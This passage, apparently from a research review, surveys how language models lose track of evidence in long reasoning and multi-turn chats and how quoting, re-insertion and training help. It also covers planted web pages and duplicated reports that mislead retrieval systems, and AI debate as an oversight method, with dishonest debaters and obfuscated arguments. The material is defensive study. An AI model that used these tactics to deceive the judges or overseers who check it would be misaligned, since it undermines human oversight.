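One reason a second copy of the evidence might help is that most language models process text from left to right, so their internal representation of the first copy cannot depend on anything that comes later. A model that rereads the abstract after asking which animals the study used can process "in mice" as the answer to that question.

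### Attention and use

To choose each new token, a language model gives a weight to every earlier token and combines their information in those proportions. It does this in many parallel components called attention heads. The weights in each head add up to one, so any weight on the model's own text leaves less for the evidence. If a 300-token abstract shared the weight equally with 100 tokens of instructions, it would get 75%. After the model had written 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the abstract would get 9%. Real weights are far from equal, and a head can put nearly all its weight on one distant word, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce the evidence's share this much.

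Attention weights alone are not enough to tell whether a model is using the evidence in its context. Late in its reasoning, a model may not attend to the abstract because it wrote "the mouse study" earlier and can get the species from that phrase. An attention head may also give "in mice" a high weight even though later layers don't use the head's output.

Most of the evidence here comes from vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and reason about it in text. The evidence conflicts. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, found that attention to the image fell less during correct responses than during incorrect ones. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, found that attention followed a similar course in correct and incorrect responses. They also hid the image and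 measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. By this measure, correct responses still depended on the image late in the reasoning, while incorrect ones stopped depending on it sooner.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tried rewarding a model for attending to the image. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 51.8%, barely above the 51.6% it reached when they rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers.

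### Looking something up after reasoning

*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) studied the same problem in text. Its prompts contained a long list of numbers, each paired with a random string. In a direct lookup, the model had to give the string for a stated number. In the combined task, it first had to solve a mathematics problem whose answer was the number to look up. The list stayed in the prompt throughout.

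The table shows accuracy for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | Correct number supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| ProLong 8B | 79.5% | 7.7% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

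With prompts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 25.5% on direct lookups and 2.2% after reasoning.

The last column comes from a test of whether the models had just lost track of the number. Whitecross and Rahimi took cases in which a model had solved the problem and begun to look up the string. They cut off its text at that point and inserted the correct number, formatted exactly as in the list, so the model only had to copy the rest of the line. In one case, Qwen3 had correctly worked out 2880, recited more than 250 numbers from the list and then given the wrong string. It gave the same wrong string again when it was supplied with the start of the right line.

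Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the reasoning distracts models from the list, but the amount of extra reasoning does not predict the size of the drop. ProLong had the largest drop and wrote an average of only 91 more tokens than in direct lookups, while R1-Distill wrote nearly 2,000 fewer. R1-Distill also failed to attempt a lookup in 59% of the cases where it had solved the problem, which is a different fault from copying badly. Some of the damage may come from combining two tasks. Putting unrelated text of the same length before a direct lookup would help separate the two causes. The models are also small, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in frontier models.

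### Quoting the evidence before using it

Whitecross and Rahimi's remedy, also called RecaLLM, has the model quote its context as it reasons. To quote a piece of evidence, the model produces a special marker that opens a quotation. Until the model closes the quotation, a program allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the prompt or from the model's own earlier text. This restriction adds almost no delay, and the quotation puts the evidence next to the reasoning that depends on it.

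For compound K, a model could stop to quote "in mice at high doses" before deciding what the study showed. It could still leave out the qualifiers, as with any verified quotation. It could also quote its own earlier sentence, "high doses lowered blood pressure in the study", because the searchable text includes what the model has written. A designer concerned about faithfulness could allow quotations only from the source.

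Whitecross and Rahimi first trained models on about 1,600 examples of reasoning with quotations. They then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks, with rewards for the right answer and for quoting the right passages. The training contexts had at most about 10,000 tokens, but the benefits extended to contexts of 128,000. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. RULER tests retrieval and related skills in long prompts, and HELMET covers a wider range of long-context tasks.

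| Test | Original model | With RecaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup after reasoning, shorter prompts | 23.0% | 97.6% |
| Lookup after reasoning, longer prompts | 7.5% | 86.3% |
| RULER, average | 81.8 | 92.8 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 66.8 | 82.9 |
| HELMET, average | 37.4 | 53.5 |

The gains on lookup are the least surprising, since the training included 2,000 lookup tasks. Writing a good summary takes more than finding a passage, and summary scores improved only slightly for Qwen and fell from 39.2 to 31.0 for Llama.

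Removing the exact-copy rule lowered accuracy on lookup after reasoning from 92.8% to 72.1%, but raised it from 62.2% to 70.2% on questions that required several linked facts. Requiring exact copies can therefore reduce accuracy when exact wording matters less. Removing the reward for quoting the right passages did more harm overall, lowering the average over ten kinds of task from 71.3% to 65.5%. Both versions still used quotations, so a model trained on the same tasks without them would be needed to measure how much of the improvement came from quoting and how much from practice.

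### Taking the image away and putting it back

Images are a useful test case because a model's written reasoning rarely records everything in an image. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the image at different points while QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model, worked on visual mathematics problems. They left out the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from text alone. Accuracy was 43.1% with the image present throughout and 40.9% when it was removed halfway through. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

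Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the second half. But the result would be the same if the first half of the reasoning had recorded every relevant detail, because the model would no longer need the image. A more informative test is whether accuracy rises when the model sees the image again.

Their method, Take-along Visual Conditioning, puts a compressed copy of the image back into the context during reasoning, with a prompt such as "Let me see the image again." It can do this several times, but their first implementation did it once, at the midpoint. They also trained models on examples that showed the image a second time in this way. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2-VL 7B on three visual mathematics benchmarks.

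| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9% |
| Ordinary training on reasoning examples | 38.3% |
| Image re-inserted only during use | 41.0% |
| Image re-inserted only during training | 41.4% |
| Image re-inserted during both | 43.2% |

Re-inserting the image when the model was answering added 2.7 points over ordinary training. Training with the image re-inserted added slightly more, even though the image was not re-inserted when the model answered. Compressing the image did not reduce accuracy, so a detailed copy was unnecessary on these benchmarks. A 72-billion-parameter model trained with the full method averaged 43.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for QVQ, the model that had generated the training examples. Training took ten hours on 64 GPUs for the small model and about four days for the large one.

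Tian and colleagues tested re-insertion without retraining. They first stopped three vision-language models at various points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or declined. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, final accuracy was more than two points below its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of the errors by one model, Vision-R1, as misreadings of the image and 33% as faulty logic.

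They then showed the image again at four roughly even intervals, which gave the gain of about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. For comparison, they inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back" at similar points without showing the image. Averages over four benchmarks show the effect of this reminder alone.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Reminder only | Image shown again |
|---|---|---|---|
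| VLAA-Thinker 7B | 49.1% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| Vision-R1 7B | 50.4% | 51.0% | 51.7% |

The reminder contained no evidence, yet it produced between two-fifths and half of the improvement. One would expect this if part of the problem is that models fail to consult evidence they already have. A test of re-injection therefore needs a reminder-only control. Without one, researchers would attribute some of the reminder's effect to the second copy of the evidence.

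### Training as the rival remedy

Re-insertion takes extra computation every time someone uses the model. The alternative is to train the model once so that it keeps using the evidence, with no change to how it runs afterwards.

Tian and colleagues' version, VAPO, uses short claims about each training image, half of them false. GPT-5 wrote the claims without seeing the question. During training, the program interrupts the model's reasoning at 20 points and has the model judge whether a claim is true. The model earns a reward for correct judgements, with later judgements weighted more heavily, but only if its final answer is also right.

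These interruptions also directly test whether the model forgets the image. Late in its reasoning, the untrained model was barely better than chance at judging claims about the image, although the image was still in its context. After training, it judged about 90% of claims correctly throughout its reasoning. Some of that improvement must come from practice at judging claims, but accuracy on ordinary benchmarks also rose.

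Chen and colleagues' Remember-R1 adds three rewards to the usual one for a right answer. The first is for mentioning details of the image, especially late in the reasoning, the second is for sustaining attention to the image, and the third is for directing that attention to the regions that matter for the question. For compound K, the first would correspond to a reward for mentioning "mice" near the end of the reasoning. A model could earn that reward by using the word in a false statement, so the reward for a right answer has to discourage this.

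A third method, Gong and colleagues' RAPO, rewards the model when hiding the image would change what it writes next. It applies this reward at the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain how to continue.

All three methods have a suitable control, the same base model trained with reinforcement learning but without the rewards for using the image. Each method's average covers a different set of benchmarks, so only the two RAPO rows are comparable with each other.

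| Method | Base model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With rewards for using the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.6% | 51.6% | 56.0% |
| Remember-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 52.4% | 54.8% | 57.6% |
| RAPO | Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.6% | 53.4% | 55.1% |
| RAPO | Qwen3-VL 2B | 37.2% | 40.8% | 43.0% |

The extra rewards added 1.7 to 4.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for much of the total gain, and most of it for the larger RAPO model. Removing Remember-R1's reward for attention lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 3.3 points on one and by less than two on each of the others. Tian and colleagues, however, did not gain from rewarding attention alone, so attention may be a useful target only alongside rewards for what the model writes.

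Chen and colleagues also report that Remember-R1 beats Take-along Visual Conditioning, by 62.2% to 53.7% on average for the 7B versions. But Remember-R1 started from a newer base model, which scored 58.3% before any of this training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the remedies themselves. Gong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same base model, Qwen2-VL 7B, for each method. Take-along Visual Conditioning scored 29.9%, ordinary reinforcement learning 33.5% and RAPO 35.2%. The training examples still differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of re-insertion either.

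VAPO provides the best direct evidence on whether a trained model still needs to see the image again. After the model had learned to keep using the image, showing the image again at four points changed its average from 56.0% to 55.8%, and the reminder changed it to 56.1%, so neither helped noticeably.

VAPO added about half an hour to a training run of nearly 19 hours on eight GPUs, plus 38 minutes to prepare the claims. Remember-R1 needed people to check the annotations on its training images, and it kept 38,657 of those images. Chen and colleagues object that repeated image processing takes a lot of computation and may break up the reasoning, but they give no timings.

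Someone using a commercial model through a chat window can't retrain it but can paste the abstract again. Training also can't recover a source that has dropped out of the context. Because these experiments scored answers, they don't show whether either remedy makes the stated reasons more faithful.

### Repeating what the user said

In conversations, the evidence often arrives in pieces. The simulated users in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* revealed at most one piece of an instruction per turn. In one problem, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. Later messages gave the number of snowballs he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted. By the last turn, all of these details were in the model's context.

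The 39% average loss described earlier came from 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. Models tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on those early answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. Even splitting an instruction into two pieces caused a loss.

The researchers tried two kinds of repetition with two models, on programming, database queries, software commands and mathematics.

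| How the model received the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, with all repeated in a final message | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated every time | 61.8% | 65.3% |

Repeating everything at the end recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o, though some of that may come from the extra attempt the final message allowed. Repetition at every turn recovered 31% for GPT-4o mini and 18% for GPT-4o. It is the more practical method, because nobody can tell in advance which message will be the user's last. However, the model still answers early, and its early answers remain in its context.

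The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare. In both, the last message contains all the pieces, but in the fourth row an old conversation comes before it, and accuracy is 14 to 18 points lower. A model that has already written that compound K works in people may keep that answer even after being reminded of the full abstract.

### Removing the model's old replies

If old replies cause the damage, a system could remove them instead of repeating the source. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same kind of conversation and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In completed conversations, they kept every user message and replaced all the model's replies before the last one with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final reply.

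Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In a set of 264 conversations, it rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and by 6.8 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. The content of the old replies therefore mattered more than their length.

These gains are much smaller than the 16 to 18 points from repeating everything at the end. The difference favours repetition, but the two studies used different mixes of models and tasks, and repeating everything at the end also gave the model another attempt. Li and colleagues' average also includes conversations that had gone well, where an old reply may have contained useful work. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same conversations.

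Doing both amounts to starting again with all the pieces in one message. This brought both models within about two points of their original scores, but like the fresh call in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, it loses any sound reasoning in the earlier text.

Li and colleagues tried the less drastic option of replacing one reply at a time and letting the model regenerate everything after it. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of this improvement may have come from chance, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and rerunning a failed conversation can sometimes fix it. However, when they reran conversations without edits on one model, Qwen3 14B, the replacements still helped more than rerunning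 alone.

This suggests that a system should remove only harmful replies. But Li and colleagues found them by trying each replacement and scoring the result against a known answer, which a system in ordinary use does not have.

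## When does returned evidence fail to help, or mislead?

In most of the experiments so far, the evidence returned to the model was correct, but outside a benchmark it may be false. A system can also search for the wrong thing, misuse what it finds, or keep searching when no result could help. Any of these can leave an answer worse than if the model had seen nothing new. Models go wrong at different points, so no single instruction fixes them all.

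### Planted pages

Suppose someone publishes several pages claiming that compound K works in people. A search for "compound K blood pressure" finds those pages, and repeating it each round mostly finds more of them. Shin's EGSR lost only 5.5% of its SFS when he added adversarial passages, but a high SFS is little evidence that a text is true, because a text that repeats a planted passage is supported by that passage.

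In *Socrates-RAG*, Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) tested whether choosing better queries can get around planted pages. They built 48 fictional worlds of people, archives and vaults. In each, the starting documents included coordinated pages with the same wrong answer, while official records elsewhere in the searchable collection gave the right one.

Their method has a model compare the competing answers, name one unsettled premise that would decide between them, and write a query about that premise. For compound K, the premise might be which subjects the original study enrolled, and the query would look for the study's methods or registration. In the control condition, the same model wrote ordinary queries for relevant pages. Both conditions allowed two searches with three results each and used the same prompt for the final answer.

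| | Premise-directed queries | Ordinary query expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Decisive-evidence recall | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Correct when one record settled the question | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct when two linked records were necessary | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Wrong answers released | 0 | 1 |
| Output tokens | 121,771 | 66,346 |

Decisive-evidence recall is how often the system found every record it needed to settle the answer. It matches the number of correct answers, which suggests that the gain came from finding the records rather than from answering more readily. All of the gain was in the two-record worlds, where the first search typically found a record that named an archive or a storage rule, and the premise-directed method put that name into its second query. Ordinary expansion kept to broad terms and retrieved more planted copies.

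The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.039), but it rests on nine worlds in which the methods disagreed. In small preliminary tests, the two methods performed about the same when the starting documents already revealed the record's identifier or the type of official source to look for. Zhao and colleagues also ran two existing defences that only filter or combine the starting documents. Neither got any answers right, because the right answers weren't in those documents. One gave a wrong answer every time, and the other did so half the time.

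Both query methods released an answer only if it cited a suitable signed record, and Zhao and colleagues describe no forged records among the planted pages. The experiment therefore tests whether a system can find an authoritative source, but not whether it can recognise one. A trial register is an obvious authority for compound K, but many questions have no equally obvious one.

### Copies of one source

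Ten websites that reprint one press release provide one piece of evidence. An exact copy adds no information once a reader has the original. Similarly, a second reading adds none if a model always misreads the sentence in the same way. In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts evidence as independent only if it comes from a distinct study, trial or group of participants. By that definition, a follow-up paper on the same mice would not count as a second study of compound K. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that debaters that share a document collection or a tool may have the same problem.

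In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-duplicate at another outlet. They then showed models false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on memory. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, which left little room for copies to raise the rate.

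A note explaining that all three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of the false claims to accepting none, but it also rejected all the true ones. The three reports should together count as one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 64% of the false claims based on one report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting sources.

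Removing the copies before the model sees them is a more reliable remedy. In a simulated news stream, showing one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies that models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and reduced the share of truths they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. But the duplicate detector missed every copy that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checks whether a later report adds any new names or figures, caught 81% to 91% of those rewrites, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had developed from a shared source, because journalists usually add details. Neither method helps when separate sources agree to tell the same lie.

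Citations are another clue that pages share an origin, but few models use it. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models pairs of page sets that differed only in two citation links. In one set, every page traced back to a single origin, and in the other, the pages traced back to two independent origins. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with a shared origin and 93 with independent origins. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. The other nine models answered about the same way in both conditions.

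Even when a model correctly judges where its evidence came from, that judgement can be lost between steps. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised weak or circular sourcing in 97 of 100 cases. When it then answered using only its own written summary of the pages, it called the claim established in 76 of them. A summary can drop "all from one forum post" as easily as it drops "in mice". Attaching the earlier judgement to the summary as a separate label reduced the 76 cases to 3. But a label preserves a wrong judgement just as well. When a deliberately weak model supplied wrong labels, the answering models followed them in 159 of 164 cases.

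### Searches that start from the mistake

If a model has already written in its draft that compound K works in people, its next query may be "compound K human trial results". That search will return mostly results about people and may never return the mouse study. *LiveBrowseComp* found that models often base queries on their own guesses, so a mistaken draft can often affect what they search for.

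In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) used about 200 fictional worlds to measure the harm done by a user's wrong suggestion. Each model searched once with only the question and once with an added sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. The table shows how many percentage points three rates fell when the suggestion was included.

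| Model | Correct answers | Searches returned counter-evidence | Model opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Sol never gave the suggested answer when it did open the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually had the right page in its results but often didn't open it. The last three models generally read the counter-evidence and still did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

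The search tool may exaggerate the problem for the GPT models. It matched keywords, so any query containing the suggested name would favour pages with that name, even if the query was meant to test the suggestion. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found a much smaller effect on verdicts. Biased prompts changed about half of the documents that its fact-checking system retrieved, but shifted the final verdicts by no more than 4%. A biased search does less harm when the collection contains many documents that support the same conclusion.

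The order of results matters too. When Xiao and Yu put the page with the wrong answer above the page with the right one, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer significantly more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect on only one model. However, the searching models were limited to three tool calls, so they had little chance to look further.

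Telling models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often than before.

Another approach is to hide the claim from the model that answers, as EGSR does in its detailed version. This might have helped GLM-5, Haiku and MiniMax, which answered incorrectly after reading the right page. It would have done little for Luna and Sol, because they never received the right page. For those models, the query would also have to come from a model that hasn't seen the draft. Xiao and Yu's runs without a suggestion effectively test this, and Luna was 43.5 points more accurate in them. But correct suggestions generally improved accuracy, so hiding a correct draft discards useful guidance.

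A compromise is to let the model see the claim but record it as a conjecture. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built a troubleshooting system that stores a user's theory separately from what the user has observed. "The pump hums but does not start" is evidence, while "I think the valve is faulty" is only a candidate cause. The system then asks questions whose answers would distinguish between the candidates. Adding a misleading theory to ten cases lowered the system's average score from 80 to 76 out of 100, and it chose the suggested wrong cause twice. The loss was modest, but Marozzo and Liò did not give the same misleading theories to a simpler system, so the separation may not be why the loss was small.

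### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A model can also answer from memory despite receiving a correct passage, or replace a correct answer with a false one from a bad passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested both tendencies with a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a smaller set of 100 questions.

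| Model | False sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The middle column is closest to an open system, in which evidence arrives after the model has written a draft. Most models resisted the new sentence more once they had committed to an answer, and they resisted most on well-known facts. Claude adopted the false answer for 95.3% of obscure subjects but 71.7% of famous ones. This resistance helped because the sentence was false, but the same tendency could lead a model to reject a true correction. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of having already answered, because the later message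 also said that a new source disagreed.

Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five adopted its answer essentially every time. The simplest remedy is therefore to tell the model which source to rely on. For example, someone who wants to know what the compound K study found can tell the model to use only the abstract, but that instruction would be wrong for someone who wants to know whether the drug works.

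That remedy is less dependable with longer and stranger passages. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used passages on questions with more than one defensible answer, with some of the passages rewritten to be implausible. Even when told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its beliefs than when a passage agreed with them. When told to use only its own knowledge, it was 89.2% accurate with a passage that agreed with its beliefs, but 33.7% accurate with a plausible passage that contradicted them.

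Repeating the contradictory passage made the models rely on it more. This helped when the passage was supposed to determine the answer, but the remaining errors tended to favour whichever answer appeared most often in the prompt. Re-injection therefore strengthens a source's influence whether the source is good or bad. A safer design would have the model report separately what the passage states and what the model remembers, though models don't yet do this reliably. GPT-5.2 scored only 59.7 out of 100 on a task that required it to report both answers when two plausible passages disagreed.

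### Distraction and unnecessary searching

Search results can do harm even when nobody planted them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, had a false premise, or were too vague, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state.

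Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, whose rate dropped by more than half. The average for the other eight fell by 2.5 points, so for most models the harm was small compared with the gain.

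The cost is easier to see. Xie and colleagues define tokens per correctness as the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones, with a correct refusal counting as correct. The cost of a response is

generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches.

For o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but the cost per correct response kept rising up to the limit of 19. When six models searched a noisy web collection instead of current Wikipedia, the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high and accuracy was slightly lower.

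Unproductive text in the prompt can also keep a model on a bad plan. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten earlier searches to see whether they would still find a productive line of inquiry. Qwen3-Next always found one without a record. It did so 87% of the time with a record of ten searches on unrelated matters, and 23.5% of the time with a record of ten searches along a dead end. The extra length therefore accounts for 13 points of the loss and the content for the other 63.5. The content also lowered the success rates of seven other models, but only by 3.6 to 17.4 points. A system that starts a new line of search could benefit from keeping the failed searches in a log and leaving them out of the prompt.

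### When to stop and when to abstain

Another search is worthwhile only if its result could change what the system does. No search result can settle who will be president of the United States in 2075, so a system should identify such questions before it searches. In Xie and colleagues' tests, telling models they could decline to answer raised correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% and reduced the cost per correct response by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good refusals raised correct refusals to 63.4%, with a similar loss of accuracy.

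For questions that do have an answer, whether the system should give one depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c and abstaining is worth 0, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). For example, if naming the wrong species for compound K is 19 times as bad as naming the right one is good, the threshold is 95%.

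With the 10% error rate used earlier, one reading of the abstract is right 90% of the time, so the system should abstain. When two independent readings agree, they are right 98.8% of the time, which is above the threshold. A system that answers only when they agree is right in 81% of cases and wrong in 1%, so its average value is 0.81 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.62.

If the second reading copies the first, the two always agree. A system that treats them as independent will answer every time, and its average value will be 0.90 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.0, which is worse than not answering. A stopping rule based on agreement must therefore track where each piece of evidence came from and use error rates measured on similar questions instead of the model's stated confidence.

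## What follows for debate as a method of oversight?

In oversight by debate, two capable models argue before a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model. Developers use the judge's verdict to check the models' answers or to train the models. A judge who couldn't find a flaw unaided may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. In Shin's experiments, by contrast, the debaters were copies of one model that nobody had trained to persuade a judge.

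Shin's limit on closed protocols doesn't apply to the main designs for oversight by debate, because they allow new evidence after the opening answers. But the debaters usually choose that evidence, so a judge may see only true statements and still be misled.

### Shin's charge

Shin writes that several safety proposals, including doubly-efficient debate (2023) and a 2025 safety case, assume that when debate converges on accurate answers, its reasoning becomes faithful too. He attributes a similar assumption to the original 2018 debate proposal. He argues against this assumption using Theorem 1, his result that closed discussion cannot add information about the evidence.

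This criticism is fair only if these designs rely on the debaters converging, and Theorem 1 counts against them only if they also keep evidence out of the debate.

### Revealing parts of the input

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) first proposed debate as a method of oversight in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents learn by playing against themselves, as game-playing programs do.

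In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of every consideration, because each agent has a reason to raise the objection that matters most.

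This design depends on competition. Irving and colleagues hope that lying will be harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They expect training to settle into a state where both agents tell the truth, but they base this on the agents' incentives and don't assume that agents become more faithful by talking until they agree.

A debate about whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin stays hidden. When the question concerns something too large for the judge to read, the agents can reveal small parts of it. Irving and colleagues add that the agents must not be able to falsify those parts.

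"AI safety via debate" tested the method with handwritten digits that two players could see and the judge could not. An honest player named the true digit and a liar named another. They took turns revealing real pixels, and the judge, a small image classifier, chose between the two digits. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

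Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit in advance. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The 2018 experiment showed that competing players could select informative evidence for a limited judge, but it involved no language and no human judges.

### Checking one disputed step

An agent's work may be too long for a judge to check in full. Irving and colleagues illustrate a solution with a dispute over how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Alice gives a total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. A range of a million numbers takes about 20 halvings.

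In the original theory, the honest agent might need an impossibly large amount of computation to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest agent needs not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem. In the simplest version, agent A writes out all its work, agent B points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

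The judge does this by consulting an oracle, the theory's term for a source of answers from outside the debate. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it can also include search results, sensor readings and the outputs of other software.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If debater B objects, human raters judge only whether the study has such a flaw. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise B wins.

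The number of human ratings needed grows with the square of K, a measure of how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgements. For a fixed K, the number doesn't depend on the length of the review. The guarantee assumes that the agents can predict human judgements accurately and that people could, with enough time, have checked the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the raters are wrong about some questions. Another open problem is the obfuscated argument, which a dishonest agent can produce quickly but an honest one might need exponentially long to refute.

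### Quotations from a hidden text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate in ordinary language. Two models read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story. When a debater quoted it, a program checked whether the words matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that passed.

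The comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The model argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it. These results are for 2024 models on questions with clear answers, and they don't establish how debate would work with today's systems or on disputed questions.

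### Does the closed-system theorem apply?

The three designs differ in what the judge receives and in who selects it.

| Design | Evidence that reaches the judge | Who selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Digit game | Real pixels from the hidden image | Both players |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An outside answer about one step | B chooses the step, and raters or another outside source answer |
| Hidden-text debate | Arguments and verified quotations | Both debaters |

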